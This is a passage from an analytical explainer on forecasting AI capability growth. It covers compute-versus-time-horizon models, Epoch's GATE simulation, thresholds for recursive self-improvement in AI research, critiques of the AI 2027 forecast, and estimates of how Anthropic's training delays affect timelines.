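From 2019 to 2025, the horizon and compute both grew at steady rates, which implies that γ was constant. If γ remains constant, the horizon's growth rate is proportional to compute's.

Suppose compute has quadrupled every year while the horizon has doubled every seven months, and compute growth then slows to a doubling every year. Because ln 2 is half of ln 4, the horizon's growth rate halves and its doubling time rises to 14 months. Over three years the horizon would grow about sixfold instead of 35-fold.

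This result depends on the second equation, because two steady trends cannot show that one causes the other. Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at 0.454. With that value, a seven-month doubling time requires effective compute to grow about 14-fold a year, which is fourfold growth in compute multiplied by a 3.4-fold gain from better algorithms. If algorithms kept improving at that rate whatever happened to compute, halving compute growth would lengthen the doubling time to only 9.5 months. The model fits the history equally well whether or not algorithmic progress depends on compute.

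### Evidence and forecast

To test whether γ is constant, Whitfill and colleagues needed models that used the same algorithms but different amounts of compute, so they chose two families that come in several sizes, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. If γ is constant, plotting the horizon against training compute on logarithmic axes should give a straight line with the same slope for both families.

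The data fit this pattern fairly well over about four orders of magnitude of compute. With a separate starting level for each family and benchmark, a single slope explained 91% of the remaining variation in 30 data points. The line flattened at the top, perhaps because Meta trained small and large Llama models on the same amount of text. Adjusting for this raised the share explained to 95%.

Whitfill and colleagues do not consider the evidence decisive. They inferred most of the horizons from other benchmarks, and their direct measurements of Llama were less careful than METR's usual ones. The test also covers only half of the argument. Algorithms are the same within each family, so the comparison cannot show whether more compute leads to better algorithms.

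The forecast is based on OpenAI's own projections of its compute spending up to 2030, in which compute grows at about its past rate until 2028 and then slows. On this path, AI would reach a one-month time horizon at 50% reliability in 2033, instead of 2029 if the old trend continued. At 80% reliability, the delay would be seven years.

Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the remaining growth happens after the slowdown. If the horizon's growth rate halves, a milestone that was one year away takes two years, and one that was four years away takes eight. If γ also falls as compute rises, as the flattening in the Llama and Qwen data may suggest, the delays are longer still, and a one-week horizon arrives seven years late instead of two.

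The model leaves out research labour. Whitfill and colleagues assume that compute limits research and that additional researchers, human or artificial, would not speed it up. In an appendix they relax this by making research effort depend on both:

research effort = E^0.33 × L^0.67

L is the amount of labour, and the exponents come from an estimate for OpenAI, whose staff had grown 1.6-fold a year. With these values, halving compute growth reduces horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%, so adding human staff makes little difference. AI labour could matter much more, because it can grow faster than a company can hire. If compute growth fell from fourfold to twofold a year, effective labour would have to grow about 6.7-fold a year to cancel the slowdown completely.

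### Proportionality in 2026

The 2033 forecast cannot be checked yet, because the projected slowdown in compute begins around 2028. But proportionality could be tested on a speedup in 2026, when the horizon's doubling time fell from seven months to about 3.6. For proportionality to hold, compute growth would have had to rise from fourfold to about 15-fold a year. OpenAI's computing power was growing only about fourfold a year, and the world's total more slowly.

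Proportionality therefore failed as a short-term rule. Whitfill and colleagues warned that it would hold only while compute, rather than labour, limited research. METR found that AI assistance, not faster growth in training compute, caused most of Anthropic's speed-up, which suggests that this condition no longer holds. New training methods may also have contributed. Reasoning models raised capability abruptly in 2024, but the equation for A includes only smooth improvement in algorithms.

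As a result, the forecast was too cautious. METR's revised estimate for GPT-5, released in August 2025, was about 3.5 hours. Even without a compute slowdown, doubling every seven months from there would have reached a 40-hour week only in autumn 2027, but METR's estimates were already near a working week in November 2026.

### Investment and automation in GATE

Whitfill and colleagues take the growth of compute from outside their model. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a simulation of the world economy, calculates it from investment. Its three modules form a reinforcing loop:

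1. Investment pays for chips, chip factories, data centres and research into better hardware and software. Together these determine the supply of effective compute.
2. Compute for training determines which tasks AI can do, and compute for running models determines how many "digital workers" can do them.
3. AI, human labour and other capital produce the economy's output. People consume part of it and reinvest the rest, some of it in AI.

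Several balancing forces restrain this loop. Adjustment costs slow the growth of computing capacity and other capital by making rapid expansion expensive. Energy supply, the heat that computers release and physical limits on chip efficiency restrict how far computing can grow. Users can also include a resource in fixed supply, such as land.

Tasks that AI cannot do are another bottleneck, and their effect depends on what happens to displaced workers. Suppose an economy has 100 workers, and each unit of output needs one day of design and one day of assembly. With 50 workers on each task, it produces 50 units a day. If AI then does all the design at negligible cost and the designers move to assembly, output doubles to 100. If the designers leave the workforce, output stays at 50 and there is no extra income to reinvest. GATE lets users choose between these two extremes.

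Demand enters GATE mainly through the choice between consuming now and investing for later. An imaginary planner makes that choice for a single representative household to maximise the present value of its consumption. Epoch AI acknowledges that this leaves out changes in what people buy as they grow richer and in how much they want to work. GATE therefore cannot show demand for AI levelling off in one industry after another, which slows growth in the En-ROADS model of data centres. It also omits the supply of training data.

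The planner normally knows how much compute full automation will take and invests accordingly. Real investors do not know this, so an optional setting makes the planner uncertain and lets it learn from results. Epoch AI expects uncertainty to reduce early investment and slow automation.

GATE is better suited to comparing scenarios than to dating a slowdown, because users set the compute needed for full automation, the adjustment costs and many other values. Setting adjustment costs too high would cause the same error as the deployment caps in solar forecasts.

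### When AI speeds up AI research

Automating AI research would add a much faster feedback loop, because better software can start improving the next version without waiting for new factories. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines the extreme case in which AI does all the research and the amount of hardware is fixed. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. Those researchers improve the software further, but each improvement is harder to find than the last.

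The outcome depends on the return to research, r, the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of research effort. In Jones's equation, r is λ/β. When research effort rises in proportion to A, the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ−β), so it increases over time if r is above 1 and decreases if r is below 1. The table sets λ to 1 and assumes that the first doubling takes six months.

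| Doublings of software efficiency | Months if r = 0.8 | Months if r = 1 | Months if r = 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 5 | 44 | 30 | 23 |
| 10 | 148 | 60 | 35 |
| 20 | 983 | 120 | 43 |

With r at 1.25, each doubling takes 13% less time than the one before, and the equation reaches infinity after 46 months. With r at 0.8, each doubling takes 19% longer than the one before, so progress slows. But the second doubling takes 5.2 months at the higher r and 7.1 months at the lower, and ordinary measurement error could hide that difference.

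Forethought estimated r by comparing how fast software had improved with how fast the number of researchers had grown. Training efficiency for language models had doubled about every eight months, and the cost efficiency of running them about every four, so Forethought used a doubling time of six months for both. It concluded that software was probably improving faster than research effort was growing, which puts r above 1. Rates of improvement varied widely in other fields. The efficiency of training image recognition systems doubled every 16 months, and almost half of the general algorithm families in one survey had hardly improved in decades.

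Whitfill and colleagues cite an estimate of r = 0.95 for OpenAI, just below the threshold for acceleration. If research also needs experimental compute and the supply of chips is fixed, their exponent of 0.67 for labour means that acceleration would require an r of at least 1.5. With r at 0.95, the effective return is 0.67 × 0.95, or 0.64, and each doubling takes about 30% longer than the last.

Forethought acknowledges this obstacle and adds that training a new model can take months. It argues that neither is necessarily decisive, because better algorithms also reduce the compute and time that experiments and training runs need. The dispute therefore depends on whether AI researchers can learn enough from small experiments, since a lab with fixed hardware cannot run many large ones.

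### A threshold close to the estimates

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, replaced the assumption of full automation with a measure of how much AI helps researchers now. They define self-sustaining acceleration as growth that speeds up even when outside inputs, such as human labour and compute, stay fixed. It occurs if

r × h × k > 1

Here h is the proportional rise in research effort produced by one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and k is the number of points gained from a given proportional rise in algorithmic efficiency.

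They set r at 1 and k at 6.5 from past data. They chose 1 for r because algorithmic efficiency and research effort had both grown about threefold a year. Doubling efficiency then adds 6.5 × ln 2, or about 4.5 points. Acceleration sustains itself if those points at least double research effort, which requires h to be at least 1/6.5, or about 15% per point.

They estimate that h has been much lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI gave programmers no clear benefit. Even the disputed fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic's staff reported for Mythos comes to only about 9% per point over those 16 points.

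A loop below the threshold can still speed up progress considerably. With h at about 0.087, the product r × h × k is 0.56, so each 1% of progress leads to another 0.56% through better research. That leads to a further 0.31%, and so on. If outside inputs keep growing steadily, the pace eventually rises by a factor of

1 + 0.56 + 0.56² + … = 1/(1 − 0.56) = 2.3

A product of 0.5 would double the pace of progress. METR's finding that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled is therefore compatible with a loop that settles at a faster but steady rate, and also with one that is still strengthening and whose product will pass 1. Measurements of the pace alone cannot yet distinguish the two.

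The latest jump in productivity reported by Anthropic staff probably falls short of the threshold. In October 2026, employees using the company's best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as without AI, twice the gain they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express. Doubling research effort would meet the threshold only if the two models were less than 4.5 points apart, which is under two months of progress at the 29 points a year that METR estimated on Anthropic's version of the index. METR treated the survey as very weak evidence, according to Infobae, because employees answered quickly and a faster individual does not speed up the whole company equally.

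The conclusion also depends on other inputs. Cunningham and colleagues list a newer estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year. If research effort still grows threefold, r becomes ln 10/ln 3, or 2.1, and the threshold falls to about 7% per point. The same 9% would then be enough for self-sustaining acceleration. But research effort may have grown faster than threefold, which would lower r. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months.

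AI could also help with only part of the work. Suppose training has two stages, each using half of the compute, and AI makes one of them ten times as efficient. The compute needed falls to 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55 of its old level, a 1.8-fold gain. However much that stage improves, the total gain stays below twofold. Cunningham and colleagues call this kind of temporary speed-up a growth spurt. On a chart, it would look like the start of a lasting acceleration until the other stage became the bottleneck.

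Better measurements would narrow the range of forecast outcomes. Cunningham and colleagues ask AI companies to publish how fast their algorithmic efficiency is growing, how they divide their research budgets, and what share of advances AI produces. They found no public data on how much companies spend running AI models for research.

### The curve behind AI 2027

The AI Futures Project had included a feedback loop of this kind in *AI 2027*, a scenario it published in April 2025. The supporting models estimated when AI would become a "superhuman coder", able to do an AI researcher's coding much faster and more cheaply than a person. In the simpler model, each forecaster chose the 80% time horizon that AI must reach for this to happen. One chose 1.5 months and another chose ten years.

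The forecasters gave about 40% probability to a curve on which each doubling of the horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first takes T₀ months, n doublings take

T₀ × (1 − 0.9ⁿ)/0.1

They set T₀ at 4.5 months, so the total cannot exceed 45 months, however many doublings the target requires. The horizon becomes infinite at 45 months.

A pseudonymous physicist examined the code in mid-2025 and argued that this assumption largely determined the result. The table applies the formula to both thresholds and to an unrealistically low starting point, and it counts a year as 2,000 working hours.

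| Starting horizon | Required horizon | Months with steady doublings | Months with shrinking doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 1.5 months | 45 | 29 |
| 15 minutes | 10 years | 73 | 37 |
| 15 nanoseconds | 1.5 months | 206 | 45 |

Starting from a time horizon 60 billion times shorter delays the shrinking-doublings forecast by only 15 months. The 10% figure was therefore one of the most important numbers in the model, yet the original version included no uncertainty about it. The critic also fitted two accelerating curves to METR's data, and they fit almost equally well. One gave an infinite horizon by 2030 and the other a horizon of a few months.

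The model added the effect of AI on research separately, so even its "exponential" option accelerated. When the critic ran this part backwards, it implied that research had sped up since 2022 by much more than the 3% to 30% one forecaster had estimated. A more complex version of the model was supposed to start from an S-curve fitted to scores on a research benchmark. But the forecasters had assumed the curve's ceiling, and the simulation used their own estimates of the date instead of the fitted one.

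Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project replied that some of the criticisms were correct and paid the critic a $500 reward for finding errors. They maintained that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility, and that a forecaster who rejects their model still needs a better one to make decisions. They defended the infinite curve by arguing that an AI that outperforms people on tasks of every length must have an infinite horizon. A reader of the project's blog objected that such an AI would only need to exceed what one person could do in a lifetime.

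In December 2025 the AI Futures Project released the *AI Futures Model* (2025), which has separate stages for automating coding and for automating research taste, the judgement about which experiments to run. It forecasts full automation of coding roughly three to five years later than before, mainly because it represents AI's effect on research differently. 一色 (2026), in *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*, gives the model's headline dates as May 2031 for automated coding and July 2034 for superintelligence.

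The forecasts then moved earlier again. The AI Futures Project explained in an update that in 2026 Kokotajlo lowered the horizon he thought automated coding required from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. The group shortened its timelines again after METR's November report. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi puts the chance that AI will fully automate AI research in 2027 below 50% and presents this as a disagreement with the group.

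The evidence does not yet clearly favour either the critic or the forecasters. The METR horizon did accelerate, and thezvi judges that the speed-up of research at Anthropic is several months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. But *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that the scenario, like METR's chart, greatly overestimates the length of tasks AI can complete in real research. The large revisions in both directions also show that the dates depend heavily on the forecasters' judgement, even in a detailed model.

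### Estimating the effect of a delay

A structural model can still compare two futures that differ in one respect. At the end of November 2026, Anthropic said it would postpone the pretraining of its next model by six weeks. An extrapolated curve has no variable for such a decision. A forecaster could shift the curve by six weeks or leave it unchanged, but past data would not support either choice.

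The AI Futures Project used its model to estimate that the postponement delays the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). Lifland thinks the true delay is slightly longer.

The effect is small because other research continues. When the training run starts, it can use the better algorithms researchers have developed in the meantime, so the main loss is the help the new model would have given them during those six weeks. In a simplified calculation, if the new model would make research 6% faster, being without it for 42 days sets research back by about 2.5 days (42 × 0.06).

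Making researchers wait before using each new model has a larger effect than the single postponement, because it acts on the feedback loop itself by keeping them on older models every time. Anthropic also plans to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. According to Lifland, if it kept this rule throughout the period of rapid progress, full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later and automation of nearly all office work about four weeks later. A 60- to 90-day wait from January 2027, applied to every improvement in a model, would delay full automation of AI research by about two months and automation of nearly all office work by 3.5 to 5 months.

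These answers also depend on the model's structure. Whitfill and colleagues' main equation includes only the total compute for training and experiments. If Anthropic used the idle chips for experiments during the six weeks, that equation would show no delay. The AI Futures Project's estimate is higher because its model counts AI's contribution to research, and the size of that contribution is still disputed. The result will be hard to check, since nobody will observe the same six weeks without the postponement.
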